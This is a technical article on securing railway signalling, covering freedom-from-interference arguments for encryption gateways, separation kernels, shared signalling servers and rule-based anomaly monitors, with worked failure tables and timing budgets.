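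The public record gives this reply some support. Athar and colleagues list six rail incidents between 2008 and 2023, and attackers reached a control channel in only two, both in Poland, one of them at Łódź. Public reports of attackers directly compromising the safety-critical core remain comparatively rare, though railways do not report every incident. In many disturbances, fail-safe design has brought trains to a stop.

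The reply fails when the attacker produces something that passes the equipment's checks, such as a forged order with a valid code or a malicious change to both channels. A believable but false report that a section is clear would mislead a faultless interlocking, just as the track circuit at Fort Totten did. Altered configuration data would also pass, because the processors would correctly apply the wrong rules.

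The safety case can also miss combinations of faults. The formula for two channels assumes that a second fault will probably not occur during the hour it takes to find the first. An attacker can cause both within a second, or hide the first by making a screen show that all is well, as the Cambrian signallers' screen did by accident.

An attack that ends in a correct stop can still undermine the safety case if it is repeated often enough. The radio block centre on the Cambrian line restarted 10 to 12 times a year, and each time safety depended on a signaller's check. If someone could force a restart every day, the railway would rely on that check at least 30 times as often. Adelard's list of hazards includes an emergency stop after which frightened passengers climb down onto the track.

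## The argument that an added security function does no harm

To keep intruders out of its signalling network, a railway has to add something to it, such as a device that encrypts messages or a filter that drops unexpected ones. The approved safety case did not account for this addition. Before the addition goes into service, someone has to show freedom from interference, which means that the new function cannot cause or hide a dangerous failure of a safety function.

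The risk that an added device will hide a failure is easy to overlook. Suppose a new device kept connections alive over a poor network by answering heartbeat messages in place of an object controller. It would never move a set of points, but if the controller failed, the interlocking would go on receiving normal replies and might leave a signal at proceed that should have gone to stop.

### What the standards require

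The 2018 edition of EN 50129, as NPSA quotes it, requires a safety case to describe how IT security threats to safety-related functions "have been evaluated and how protection against them has been achieved". This requirement covers attacks, while the standard's ordinary rules on faults, independence and modification cover any harm the protection itself might cause.

The 2026 edition covers the cybersecurity side of functional safety "only to the extent consistent with the application of the relevant standards". The contents list of CENELEC's 2024 draft puts cybersecurity in a chapter on elements with a different life cycle, along with reused equipment and engineering tools. This makes sense because a signalling computer may stay unchanged for decades while its security software needs frequent updates.

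The 2025 draft of IEC 63452 includes a requirement titled "Cybersecurity shall not adversely impact essential functions". Europe's Rail's *System Description* (2026), part of the EU-Rail partnership's security specifications, counts every function needed to operate the railway as essential, including traffic control, braking and doors. On that reading, the draft requires more than freedom from interference. For example, a gateway that failed once a week and set the signal to stop each time would not compromise safety, but it would disrupt trains. The wording may still change. According to Europe's Rail's *Release note ESPR1.1* (2026), the partnership checked its specifications against a draft from January 2025.

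Europe's Rail's *Support for Essential Functions* (2026) marks ten of the partnership's security requirements as helping essential functions and fifteen as harming them, in each case by reducing availability. For example, a component must close a connection if the other side's certificate does not match the expected address, so a mistyped address cuts the link.

A signalling engineer would find this pattern reassuring, since a lost link puts signals to stop. But the list covers only requirements that work as intended and mistakes in setting them up, not a component under an intruder's control. Also, many of the remedies are procedures, such as training the staff who enter the addresses.

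### Deutsche Bahn's security boxes

Schlehuber and colleagues started from a network in which DB encrypted only the traffic between its operating centres and its interlockings, so orders from an interlocking to the object controllers travelled unencrypted.

The team followed IEC 62443 in dividing the new design into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a communication channel between zones. Every device, program and user belongs to exactly one zone or conduit. Based on its risk analysis, DB assigned every zone a security level (SL) of 2 or 3, so the design has to withstand deliberate attacks.

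The part of IEC 62443 that the team used has no guidance on securing conduits, so they worked out their own. The draft of IEC 63452 now has an annex on the subject. On conduits between zones of the same level, such as the links to the trackside, they put a security box beside every object controller. The box encrypts and decrypts messages, does basic filtering, and limits floods of traffic. It runs on its own rugged hardware and can replace a network switch, so DB can fit it during an ordinary upgrade. A matching device in the interlocking building encrypts and decrypts at the other end.

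Conduits between zones of different levels need more control. For example, DB planned an application layer gateway for the link between the interlocking and the maintenance data system. The gateway inspects the contents of messages as well as their addresses. It passes only the connections on an approved list and reports anything unusual to a security centre, where an operator can change the gateway's rules or cut off a zone.

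A RaSTA message goes into one box and comes out of the other unchanged, so the interlocking and the object controller exchange the same messages as before and need no new software. Schlehuber and colleagues conclude that DB can update the boxes without affecting the safety approval. They rejected ordinary commercial anti-virus software for the interlocking network because its side effects would be too hard to identify and control.

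European plans have since moved towards building security into the signalling equipment itself. In the Europe's Rail architecture, new interlockings and object controllers protect their own connections. Older equipment that cannot do this sits behind a separate device, called a security proxy, and each such component needs its own risk assessment. An arrangement like DB's is therefore most relevant to the large stock of signalling already in service, where engineers have the strongest reason to leave the safety equipment unchanged.

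### The argument in five steps

The engineers first draw a boundary between the security function and the safety equipment and list everything that crosses it. For a gateway beside an object controller, the list includes a network cable, a power feed, the air in the cabinet, and whatever a technician plugs in. *Challenges and Approaches in Securing Safety-Relevant Railway Signalling* (Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues, 2017) describes the security part as a shell that every message has to pass through to reach the safety equipment.

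The 2017 paper also proposes measurable limits at the boundary, for example on how often the security part may be unavailable. The safety authority would approve these limits and the controller together. If the gateway later changed, the railway would have to show only that the gateway still met the limits.

Next, the engineers give the gateway no safety credit, so that no claim in the safety case depends on it working. They can check this by removing the gateway from the safety case and seeing whether every claim still holds. If an object controller met its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour only because the gateway discarded damaged messages, the gateway would need evidence at SIL 4, which commercial network equipment does not normally have.

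This rule also keeps designers from dropping the safety code as redundant, which they might do because encryption that authenticates messages detects random damage too. Without the safety code, the gateway would be performing a safety function. UNISIG avoids this by keeping EuroRadio's own code underneath TLS.

The engineers then assume that the gateway can fail in any way. They look only at what it can do through the network cable, which is to send some sequence of bits at some time, or to send nothing. Studying its software for likely faults would be hopeless, because the product may contain millions of lines of code. NPSA recommends either isolating equipment that has no safety role or treating it as untrustworthy and putting barriers in its way. Engineers cannot isolate a gateway from the link it protects, because it sits in the middle of that link.

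The next step, and the central one, is to show that anything the gateway could do looks to the controller like a fault that the safety case already covers. *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020), which describes software that checks signalling messages for suspicious patterns, likewise argues that the signalling stays fail-safe because the safety case already covers the way the software can fail.

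Finally, the engineers look for anything besides messages that the gateway and the controller share, such as a power supply, because the controller can discard a bad message but not a fault that arrives through its power supply.

### One gateway, seven failures

The example in the table is a gateway on the link between an interlocking and a signal's object controller. The link uses RaSTA with its unkeyed safety code.

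| What the gateway does | Existing defence | Resulting state | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes silent | Time-out at both ends | Signal at stop | Delays, and perhaps degraded operation |
| Delays messages | Time stamps, time-out | Controller discards old orders and, without a fresh one, puts the signal to stop | Any delay below the limit still counts against the time budget |
| Corrupts messages | Safety code | Controller discards them | The code must be long enough for a faulty gateway as well as a noisy cable |
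| Repeats messages | Sequence numbers | Controller ignores the copies | A flood of copies must not slow the controller's self-tests |
| Sends messages to the wrong controller | Sender and receiver identifiers | Wrong controller discards them, right one times out | Identifiers must be unique wherever the gateway can send |
| Stops encrypting and passes everything | None | Trains run normally | Nobody may notice that the protection has gone |
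| Obeys an intruder and forges orders | None, because the forger can calculate a valid safety code | Signal may show proceed into an occupied section | A wrong-side failure |

Engineers have to fill in such a table for each direction, because reports also travel back to the interlocking. If a gateway loses a report that a section has become occupied, the interlocking's time-out should make it treat the section as occupied anyway. If an intruder forges a report that the section is clear, the interlocking has no more defence than the controller has against a forged order.

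The failure in the top row is safe, but it stops a signal or set of points from working. If a railway fits 1,000 gateways and each goes silent once in 20 years, the new equipment will cause about 50 such failures a year.

The row on corruption depends on how often the network is assumed to damage messages, a figure the safety case may not state prominently. Suppose the link uses a 32-bit safety code and carries ten messages a second, and the safety case assumes that the network damages at most one message in a million. The controller would then accept about 8.4 × 10⁻¹² damaged messages per hour, which is negligible. If a memory fault in the gateway starts to damage every other message, enough good ones still arrive to keep the link alive, so the time-out is not triggered. While the fault lasts, the controller accepts about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ damaged messages per hour, more than 800 times its limit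 of 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The safety case covered corruption only at the rate expected on a good cable, an assumption it did not state. It therefore does not support the argument, and the supplier has to choose a longer error-detecting code or show that the controller closes any link with too many errors.

The controller also has to cope with the load of repeated messages. Europe's Rail requires a component to work normally after a flood of traffic, and recommends testing this by saturating the network for at least a minute and checking the component 30 seconds later. The supplier of a signalling controller would also want to know how the flood affected its self-tests.

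A gateway that stops encrypting creates no hazard by itself, since the link is then as it was before encryption was added. But the signalling will not reveal the fault, because RaSTA works equally well without encryption. The gateway at the other end should therefore refuse unencrypted traffic, so that the link fails and the fault is noticed.

### Fitting into one second

Even a gateway that works perfectly adds delay. Suppose the controller may act on an order only if it is at most 1,000 milliseconds (ms) old. The controller measures that age from its own last message, so the 1,000 ms has to cover the time for that message to reach the interlocking, for the interlocking to prepare its next order, and for the order to travel back. Ordinary traffic uses up to 700 ms of this.

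Encryption adds four operations to the round trip, because one gateway encrypts each of the two messages and another decrypts it. At 20 ms each, these operations add 80 ms. The worst case rises to 780 ms, which is still 220 ms under the limit.

Suppose that the gateways renew their keys once a day and hold back all traffic for 400 ms while they do it. An order caught in the pause could be 1,180 ms old when it arrives. The controller discards it and, if no fresh order comes in time, sets the signal to stop. The order could still be too old even if encryption took no time, because the 700 ms delay without encryption and the 400 ms pause add up to 1,100 ms.

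| Worst case | Age of the order | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 700 ms | 300 ms |
| With encryption | 780 ms | 220 ms |
| With encryption during a key renewal | 1,180 ms | −180 ms |

The failure is right-side, but a signal that goes red every day for no reason disrupts the service, and staff might look for a way round it. One remedy is for the gateways to agree the new key in the background and switch over only when it is ready. In Europe's Rail's approach, where two channels carry a safety-related connection, a component may re-establish only one at a time after renewing its certificates. Each network interface also has its own certificate, so renewing one does not affect the other connection.

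Raising the limit to 1,200 ms would be simpler, but it would let a withdrawn permission stay in force longer. A train at 45 mph covers about four metres in the extra 200 ms, which may not matter at a particular signal. But the limit is part of the safety case, so changing it would reopen the approval, which the railway wanted to avoid.

The supplier also has to measure the longest encryption time, not the average. If encryption delayed one order in 100,000 by 350 ms instead of 80 ms, that order would arrive 1,050 ms old. At ten orders a second, the controller would discard about nine orders a day.

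### Power, heat and the maintenance port

The gateway and the controller often share a cabinet, and some faults can pass between them without any message being sent. A short circuit in the gateway, for instance, can pull down the voltage of a shared power supply. A controller that loses power completely goes to its safe state, but low voltage is harder to analyse because it can disturb both of the controller's channels at once. A separate supply for the gateway, or a fuse that disconnects it quickly, deals with most of this problem.

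Heat may make the controller less safe even within its permitted temperature range. By a common rule of thumb, electronics fail about twice as often when they run 10 °C hotter. If a gateway warms the cabinet by that much, each channel's dangerous failure rate might rise from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The rate at which independent faults disable both channels is proportional to the square of this figure, so with faults that last an hour it would rise fourfold, from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

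That is still well below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹, but there is less room for failures that affect both channels together. In the cooler cabinet, about one in 2,000 dangerous channel failures could affect both channels without exceeding the limit. In the warmer one, only about one in 4,800 could, so the engineers need a much stronger argument that the channels are independent. A supplier that checked only the temperature range would miss this.

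The gateway also has a maintenance port and usually a connection for remote updates, and either one gives people a new way to reach the link. Europe's Rail specifies a maintenance command that returns a component to its factory settings, and notes that the component will probably not work afterwards. The stated precautions are regular checks of access rights and staff training. An intruder with such access could do more than stop a signal, because someone who can reconfigure the gateway may be able to cause the case described in the last row of the table.

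Locks do not remove this risk. Europe's Rail assumes that a cabinet door can resist opportunist crime, and notes that outdoor cabinets have no room or building around them. Components also need a numbered seal and a sensor that reports an opened housing. DB planned similar alarms on its junction boxes. These measures help the railway detect a break-in, but someone still has to notice the alarm and act on it while the intruder is at the cabinet, where the last stretch of cable to the controller is unencrypted.

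Two gateways on two channels may not be independent, because they probably run the same software and get their certificates from the same service. NPSA's questions about combined systems include whether security invalidates an assumption of independence and whether the parts share vulnerabilities. A faulty update could stop both gateways sending at once, which the controller's time-out would handle. If an intruder took over both, the two copies of a forged order would match, so comparing them would not reveal the forgery.

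### No worse than before, or safe enough

Whether the railway can accept the forgery row depends on whether it claims that the signalling is no worse than before the gateways were added, or that the signalling is safe enough. People often treat these claims as the same. The 2017 paper, for example, states that the security part must have "no negative effect" on the safety part, which could mean either.

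Before DB added its boxes, anyone who could get onto the network between an interlocking and its object controllers could send a false order with a valid safety code. Now an intruder has to break the encryption, take control of a box, or reach the short cable behind one. If this is harder than getting onto the old network, fewer people can do it. An intruder who controls a box can do no more to a signal than an intruder on the old network could. The signalling may therefore be no worse than before, even though a captured box can cause a collision.

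This does not show that the signalling is safe enough. The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour still applies, and the controller cannot reject the forged order. To demonstrate that the limit is met, the supplier would have to estimate how often someone will capture a gateway, and nobody can defend such an estimate.

Encryption delay gives the opposite result. An order to return a signal to stop now arrives 40 ms later, because it goes through two of the four operations, and a train at 45 mph covers nearly a metre in that time. This is, strictly speaking, worse than before, but it is still safe enough because the safety case already allows for orders up to 1,000 ms old.

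Adding a gateway can make a link less secure. For example, no outsider could reach a cable that runs between two cabinets in a locked room and has no other connection. A gateway that receives new filter rules from a distant security centre would give that link its first route to the outside world. NPSA advises engineers to treat a whole system as open to cyber attack unless they can guarantee that its network is isolated, and they could no longer guarantee this once the gateway was installed.

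A safety argument that relies on comparison with the old system also carries over any faults in that system, as happened on the Cambrian line with the unfinished French design. Much signalling now in service dates from a time when safety cases hardly considered attackers, so being no worse than before can be a low standard.

The IEC 63452 draft puts the two kinds of reasoning under separate headings. One compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk, which helps to judge whether a system is safe enough. The other takes requirements from a reference system, so it compares the new system with an existing one. An assessor should find out which kind a railway has used before accepting its conclusion.

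Meeting the performance limits at the boundary is also not enough to show that the security function is harmless. A gateway controlled by an attacker could meet every limit, staying available all day and delivering each message within 20 ms, and still forge one order in a million.

The rule that the gateway gets no safety credit poses a deeper difficulty. If the gateway alone provides the defence against masquerade that EN 50159 requires on a category 3 network, the safety case depends on it. NPSA concludes that a security mechanism is arguably part of the safety system if it guarantees something the safety system needs. NPSA also points out that EN 50159 gives no protection against misuse "coming from authorised sources", so the safety case has to address that misuse separately. A captured gateway behaves like an authorised source, because the controller accepts whatever comes out of it.

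EPSF's *Strategic position report* (2025), which the French rail safety authority drew up with manufacturers and operators, proposes a list of security components whose design guarantees that no update can compromise safety. Its example is a firewall that a railway could upgrade without affecting the approval of the controllers around it. For the first five rows of the table, a gateway could qualify for this list. It could not qualify if it were the only defence against forgery, because a bad update might remove that defence while trains kept running normally.

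A railway can solve this problem in three ways. The cleanest is to put a keyed code inside the safety layer, as EuroRadio does and as Heinrich proposes for RaSTA. The controller would then reject the forged order, and the gateway would really need no safety credit. The drawback is that the approved safety software would contain cryptography.

The railway could instead show that unauthorised people cannot reach the network, so that masquerade is negligible even without the gateway. This may work inside a guarded building but is much harder along the track. CENELEC's *EN 50159:2026* (2026) applies to existing systems only when a railway extends or changes them, so a project that adds gateways to an old link should expect to justify the network's category again.

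The remaining option, probably the realistic one for much existing equipment, is to accept that safety depends on the gateway. The safety case would name forgery as a cause of the hazard, refer to the cybersecurity case for evidence that the gateway can resist the expected attackers, and list the gateway's upkeep as a safety-related application condition. A technician who switched off the encryption for an afternoon to trace a fault would then be breaking a safety rule, and the railway would have to protect its trains by other means until the encryption was back on.

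## Security software on the same computer as safety functions

When a gateway sits beside an object controller, attackers can still forge orders on the cable between them, so Schlehuber and colleagues wanted to keep that cable as short as possible. Running the security software on the controller itself keeps messages encrypted until they are inside the computer. Heinrich takes this approach in a 2021 thesis, replacing the physical separation between safety and security with a virtual one, which reduces the attack surface.

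A separate gateway can affect the controller only through messages, power and heat. A program on the same computer also shares the controller's memory, processor time and network hardware, and the argument for freedom from interference has to cover all of them.

### Why the strictest grade spreads

A program that writes a security log may run on the same computer as the program that moves the points. If a bug makes the logger write one number past the end of its own storage, it could overwrite the record of whether the points are locked. Safety codes and time-outs cannot catch this error because no message has passed between the two programs.

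SYSGO's *IT Security Architecture for the next Generation of Control and Safety Technology* explains that EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway software, requires all the software on a computer to meet the highest SIL present unless the supplier proves that the lower-SIL parts cannot affect the rest. Without that proof, even a logger running beside a SIL 4 function must be developed to SIL 4.

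Treating security software as SIL 4 software is unworkable. Engineers usually take their encryption from open-source libraries such as OpenSSL, whose developers did not follow SIL 4 methods, and those libraries need frequent fixes. Schlehuber and colleagues reported in 2017 that a safety-relevant change needs a new approval, which typically takes several months. If approval takes four months and a fix comes out every two months, the controller always runs with a known weakness. The remaining option under the rule is to prove that the security software is independent of the safety functions.

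### How a separation kernel keeps programs apart

The usual tool for running security software on the same computer as safety functions is a separation kernel, a small operating system that does little except keep programs apart and control how they communicate.

Each program runs in a partition with its own list of permitted memory addresses. Hardware in the processor compares every address the program uses with that list. If the logger tries to write to the record of the points, the hardware blocks the write and the kernel can stop the logger. According to Global Railway Review's *certMILS eases security certification of railway systems*, the kernel also has to clear the processor's registers, its small internal stores, so that one program's data do not reach the next. The evidence for this separation is the table of addresses, which an assessor can check for overlaps, and tests in which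 a program deliberately breaks the rules.

A program confined to its own memory can still take too much processor time, so the kernel gives each partition a fixed time slot in a repeating cycle. In a 100 ms cycle, the safety program might get 40 ms and the security programs 50 ms, with 10 ms spare. If the encryption software gets stuck in a loop, the kernel interrupts it at the end of its slot and the safety program starts on time. The supplier has to show that the safety program's longest possible run fits into 40 ms, which is harder than measuring a typical run.

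The partitions still have to exchange messages, because the encryption software must pass decrypted orders to the safety software. The kernel allows only the channels that the designer has listed. Birkholz, Krauß and colleagues (2018), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Safety and Security Applications on Railway Command*, argue that this restriction gives the safety case its structure, because engineers know exactly where security can influence safety. Engineers must still make the same argument for each listed channel as they would for a gateway, because the kernel controls which partitions may exchange messages but cannot check whether their content is correct.

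Devices can bypass the processor's memory protection. A network card, for example, often writes incoming data straight into memory to save time, so the processor does not check the address. A second hardware unit has to check the addresses that devices use. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) argues that protection at the component making a request is poorly suited to enforcing rules across a whole chip. The alternative is to identify the requester and check its rights at the memory or device being accessed. Either way, the evidence has to cover every component on the board that can write to memory, so a proof about the kernel alone is not enough.

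All of this assumes that the right kernel is running. In a measured start-up, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece, stores it in a tamper-resistant chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and only then starts that piece. A remote computer can later compare the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. The comparison detects a replaced kernel but does not prevent it from starting. A secure start-up refuses to run software without a valid signature. Neither method detects changes an intruder makes after start-up.

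The kernel is a single point of failure, so it needs the highest SIL on the machine. Suppliers can achieve this because a kernel is small enough to analyse thoroughly, and some use mathematical proofs. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) surveyed twenty kernels and found that industrial developers used formal methods mainly to obtain certificates.

The kernel needs a separate security evaluation to show that it resists attack, because a SIL certificate does not cover this. *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (Furgel and Saftig, 2016) sets the minimum for such evaluations at level 5, with additions, on the seven-level scale of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Neither the SIL certificate nor the security certificate covers the tables of addresses, slots and channels that a supplier writes for a particular controller, and even a perfect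 kernel would enforce a table that gave the logger access to the points.

### Caches and processor cores

Programs in separate partitions can still slow each other down. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and the security software fills the cache with its own data during its time slot. When the safety program resumes, it has to fetch its data from the slower main memory again.

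A 2 MB cache with 64-byte blocks has 32,768 blocks, and refilling it at 60 nanoseconds a block takes about 2 ms. Suppose the safety program needs 30 ms of its 40 ms slot to control the points and uses the remaining 10 ms for self-tests. A full round of tests takes five minutes of processor time, so it finishes in 50 minutes, within the hour the safety case assumes. If refilling the cache takes 2 ms from every slot, only 8 ms is left for the tests, and a round takes about 62 minutes.

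The hazard rate barely changes, but the detection time in the safety case is now wrong. Nobody would notice this, because every order still arrives on time.

Modern processors make interference between programs worse because they have several cores, which run programs simultaneously. Time slots on one core don't limit a program on another, and both programs use the same route to main memory. If the safety program spends 10 ms of its 30 ms waiting for memory, and traffic from another core triples each wait, the program needs 50 ms and overruns its slot. A properly independent watchdog would detect the overrun and put the controller into its safe state.

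A designer can leave the other cores idle during the safety program's slot, but this wastes much of the processor. The designer can instead limit each program's memory accesses and pause it when it reaches the limit. *H-MBR* (2025) builds such a limit into a hypervisor, the software that lets several operating systems share one computer. It describes isolation in time as an active area of research because programs compete for shared hardware, whereas partitioning has already advanced isolation in memory. A supplier who wants to use several cores therefore cannot simply cite an established method.

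Caches can also leak encryption keys, because a program can time its own memory reads to get clues about what another program has just used. Birkholz and colleagues propose emptying the cache whenever the kernel switches to or from a program that handles confidential data. This also makes the delay more predictable, but the safety program then has to wait for the cache to refill every time.

### The Haselnuss controller

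The most developed railway design of this kind comes from Haselnuss, a German research project whose partners included DB, the Fraunhofer security institute, the Technical University of Darmstadt and SYSGO, which sells the separation kernel. In *Security Requirements Engineering in Safety-Critical Railway Signalling Networks*, Heinrich, Vateva-Gurova and colleagues (2019) derived security requirements from the threats to an unprotected signalling system and based the architecture on those requirements. The project identified 14 requirements, including secure key storage, secure updates and detection of tampering.

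In the basic design, a SIL 4 object controller program runs in one partition. Uncertified security programs, such as a firewall and an encrypted tunnel endpoint, run in other partitions. Another program looks for suspicious orders. The kernel is certified to SIL 4, and a TPM holds the keys and the start-up fingerprints.

SYSGO describes a version with three processors for reaching SIL 4. Two run only the safety program, as a two-out-of-two pair with hardware monitors comparing their results. The third handles all outside communication and runs the security software. This avoids most of the trouble with caches and cores, since the safety program no longer shares a processor with the security software. Much of the separation is still physical, but within one housing.

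An attacker who controlled the third processor could send the same forged order to both safety processors, as with a captured gateway, and the monitors would not detect it. Heinrich's keyed extension of the safe transport protocol would prevent this if the safety processors checked the keyed code themselves. But in the three-processor layout the TPM connects directly to the third processor, so the safety processors would need a way to get their keys that an intruder there could not exploit.

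In 2018 the project had built little of this. Birkholz and colleagues still had to specify how the controller would handle upgrades and security incidents, measure how the kernel and security software affected the timing of the safety program, and discuss certification with the German Federal Railway Office (EBA). They wrote that they believed the safety case could remain valid if the security software's only effects were delays and losses that the safety program already tolerated. By the end of 2020, SYSGO stated more firmly that existing safety certificates could remain in place when security programs changed.

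Eckel, Kuzhiyelil and colleagues later implemented the architecture with a TPM and a separation kernel and evaluated it on a test bed. They conclude that their evaluation shows how it can be certified and approved. The tests are good evidence that the parts work together, but they cannot establish the longest possible delay, and the authority must still decide whether to approve the system.

### Shared computers in signalling centres

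Railways are also planning to run several interlockings, perhaps from different suppliers, on the same standard servers. *Final Modular Platform requirements, architecture and specification* (Fox, Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a platform for Europe's Rail. It takes the opposite approach to Haselnuss, using an ordinary commercial hypervisor with no safety role, whose misbehaviour may affect availability but never safety. This applies the black channel idea to a computer instead of a network.

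The safety software running on top must then provide all the protection. An interlocking might run as three copies on three servers, with a majority vote. But the hypervisor controls where each copy runs, and it could restart one on a server that already hosts another. A single fault in that server could then corrupt both copies in the same way, and they would outvote the correct one.

The safety software therefore has to identify the physical processor it is running on. It also needs clocks from different machines and has to detect whether an update has left an old copy running beside the new ones. Fox and colleagues propose a small program that reads this information from the hardware without going through the hypervisor. They have not settled what would uniquely identify a processor, or who would install and update the program.

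They compared three places for the security software:

- Running it directly on the host system would let one interlocking's encryption workload slow down another, so they dropped this option.
- A separate virtual machine, which they call a "soft crypto box", keeps the workloads apart. But messages between it and the interlocking pass unprotected through the hypervisor, which recreates the exposed cable in software.
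- Putting security inside each interlocking's own virtual machines avoids both problems, and they prefer it.

The preferred option still mixes software of different integrity levels, though on a smaller scale, because the hypervisor does not separate programs inside one virtual machine. The voting software has to detect any effect the security software has on its own copy. Voting works well against a fault in one copy, but an intruder might exploit the same flaw in all three.

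Fox and colleagues list many other open questions, including whether competition for memory and network capacity will become a bottleneck. They leave certification to a later document and say nobody can yet implement the specification in a way that meets all its goals. The platform also excludes the hardware that drives signals and points, so it would protect the interlocking's end of the link and leave the trackside cabinet unchanged.

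### One box or two

| | Separate gateway | Controller with a separation kernel | Shared servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected stretch | Cable from gateway to controller | Connections inside the housing | None between machines if each interlocking encrypts its own traffic |
| What an intruder in the security software can reach | Messages on the link | Messages, and the kernel if it has a flaw | Messages, and other software in the same virtual machine |
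| Evidence needed | The controller tolerates anything the gateway sends, and shared power and heat do no harm | The same for each channel, plus the kernel's certificates, its tables and worst-case timing | The safety software detects any misbehaviour of the hypervisor |
| Changing the security software | Update the gateway | Replace one partition and show that slots and channels are unchanged | Update one copy at a time |
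| Changing the processor | No effect on the controller | Repeat the timing analysis | Meant to need no new approval, but access to sensors may need checking again |

Running security software on the same computer as the safety functions removes the cable between two separate machines, which is the easiest target for someone with a key to the cabinet. But an intruder who breaks in over the network ends up closer to the safety software, with only the kernel or another processor's checks in the way.

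The separate gateway needs much less evidence, because engineers can ignore everything inside it. It is also the only one of the three that leaves existing safety software unchanged. Moving an approved object controller program onto a new kernel and new hardware means approving it again, and doing so for thousands of working controllers would cost far more than the risk from the exposed cable seems to justify. A supplier designing a new controller has to get it approved anyway, and can include the keyed code in the safety software from the start, so that even an attacker who controls the security partition cannot forge an order.

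## Security functions that can stop trains

Any security function that can reject a message will sometimes reject a genuine one, and on a railway this usually stops a train. For example, an object controller that checks a keyed code will reject forged orders, but it will also reject genuine ones if its own key has expired.

In the safety argument for a gateway, such a stop counts as a safe result that causes some delay. This is reasonable for a single stop, but less so when a railway owns thousands of devices that can each cause one, because staff then have to move the trains without the signalling.

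### Fail-safe and fail-secure

NPSA gives the example of an access system that stays locked when it fails. It is fail-secure because an attacker cannot get in, but not fail-safe because people inside cannot escape a fire.

Most signalling links that fail secure also fail safe. If the key in a signal's controller expires, the controller rejects every order from the interlocking, times out, and sets the signal to stop. Neither an attacker nor the signaller can then clear it.

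This works because a signal that receives no messages goes to stop, so blocking a stop order does no harm. For some other safety messages, silence does not stop trains. A driver makes an emergency radio call only when something is wrong, so silence is normal. If an expired key blocks the call, other drivers hear nothing and carry on. Robinson's open circuit of 1870 had the same flaw, since a broken wire looked the same as an empty line.

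NPSA describes a similar problem with equipment that calls the emergency services when a train crashes. If the call is easy to trigger, help is more likely to come, but someone could flood the emergency services with false calls. Blocking unknown callers reduces false calls but makes it more likely that a real call is rejected.

Many fire exits have a bar that opens the door from the inside while it stays locked from the outside. A signalling designer can do something similar by requiring messages that permit movement to pass every check, while letting messages that stop trains take effect even if a check fails. However, this means that anyone who can transmit can stop trains.

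NPSA suggests that a system may need a special capability, such as a manual override of the security policy, where both the threat and the safety risk are high. In signalling, this might let a signaller accept a link whose key has expired. An intruder could also exploit the override, so it needs its own protection.

### Monitors that watch and monitors that block

Authentication establishes who sent a message, but not whether the message makes sense at that moment. An order to move a set of points is harmless on empty track but can derail a train running over them. An intruder who has taken over the interlocking can send that order with a correct code, because the controllers trust the interlocking.

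Monitors look for orders like this, and some only raise an alarm. NPSA recommends monitoring even a network that is supposed to be closed, in case it is not. In *Detecting cyber attacks against railroad control systems*, Hogge (2025) checks ETCS logs against a model, built from the official specifications, of which messages may follow which. A monitor that only reads copies of messages cannot delay or change the originals, so the argument for freedom from interference is short.

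Other monitors can block messages, so their mistakes can affect trains. *Action Based Security Rules for Railway Control Systems* (2025) proposes enforceable rules for messages between interlockings, radio block centres and control centres.

### A monitor that asks the neighbours

In *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks*, Heinrich and three co-authors put the check in the trackside controllers. Normally only the interlocking has information on the state of the whole station, and a controller carries out any valid command. They gave each controller a second, authenticated channel to its immediate neighbours along the track, including the devices that detect trains.

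When a set of points receives an order to move, its controller checks with the local train detector whether the track is occupied or reserved for a route. The points move only if the track is neither.

When a signal receives an order to show proceed, its controller sends a query along the route. In the team's example, a train is to pass signal A, turn left at points W1 and stop on track 2 in front of signal N2:

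1. The detector just beyond signal A confirms that its section is empty and unreserved, marks it as reserved, and passes the query on.
2. The detector at W1 does the same, and also asks the points which way they lie so that it can send the query down the correct track.
3. The detector on track 2 makes the same check and passes the query to signal N2, which marks the end of the route and reports success to signal A.
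4. Signal A clears. If any detector had found a train or an earlier reservation, it would have sent back a refusal, the others would have released their sections, and signal A would have stayed red.

A reservation also ends when the train arrives or the signaller cancels the route. The team built in these releases because leftover reservations would gradually bring the station to a standstill. A lost release message could presumably also leave a reservation in place, which adds a new way for a train to be stopped when it should be allowed to move.

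The team tested the monitor on traffic recorded over three years in a signalling laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The laboratory runs 1:87 model trains, but it simulates the interlockings and their network messages accurately, and a German railway uses it to qualify its traffic controllers.

| | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals, points and train detectors | 16 | 29 | 60 |
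| Recorded messages | 161,444 | 313,177 | 559,728 |
| Checks the monitor ran | 28,807 | 51,205 | 77,734 |
| Neighbour messages per check, average | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Neighbour messages per check, maximum | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserted attacks missed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inserted attacks included moving points under a train, hiding a train from the interlocking, and clearing a signal into an occupied section. The extra messages take little time compared with the 6 to 18 seconds an electronic interlocking needs to set a route.

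The perfect detection score is weaker evidence than it appears because the team based the attacks on the same understanding of signalling as the rules. The test mainly confirms that the rules do what their designers intended.

If a monitor raises no false alarms in 157,746 checks, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about one in 50,000, provided real traffic resembles the recordings. A busy controller running ten checks an hour could still raise up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ false alarms an hour, or about one every seven months.

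Real traffic will also differ from the recordings. The rules leave out shunting signals, approach signals, and the overlap, which is the track beyond a signal that must stay empty in case a train overshoots. The team plans to add these cases, but each added rule could cause the monitor to refuse a legitimate movement. Model trains also don't run on rusty or leaf-covered rails, where a track circuit can fail to detect a train and give both the monitor and the interlocking false information.

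The team considers its results directly applicable to real interlockings, but a laboratory test is not enough to support that claim. A gap between research and use is common in this field. Wolsing (2026), in a dissertation on intrusion detection in industrial systems generally, criticises researchers for giving little thought to how anyone would select and deploy their detectors.

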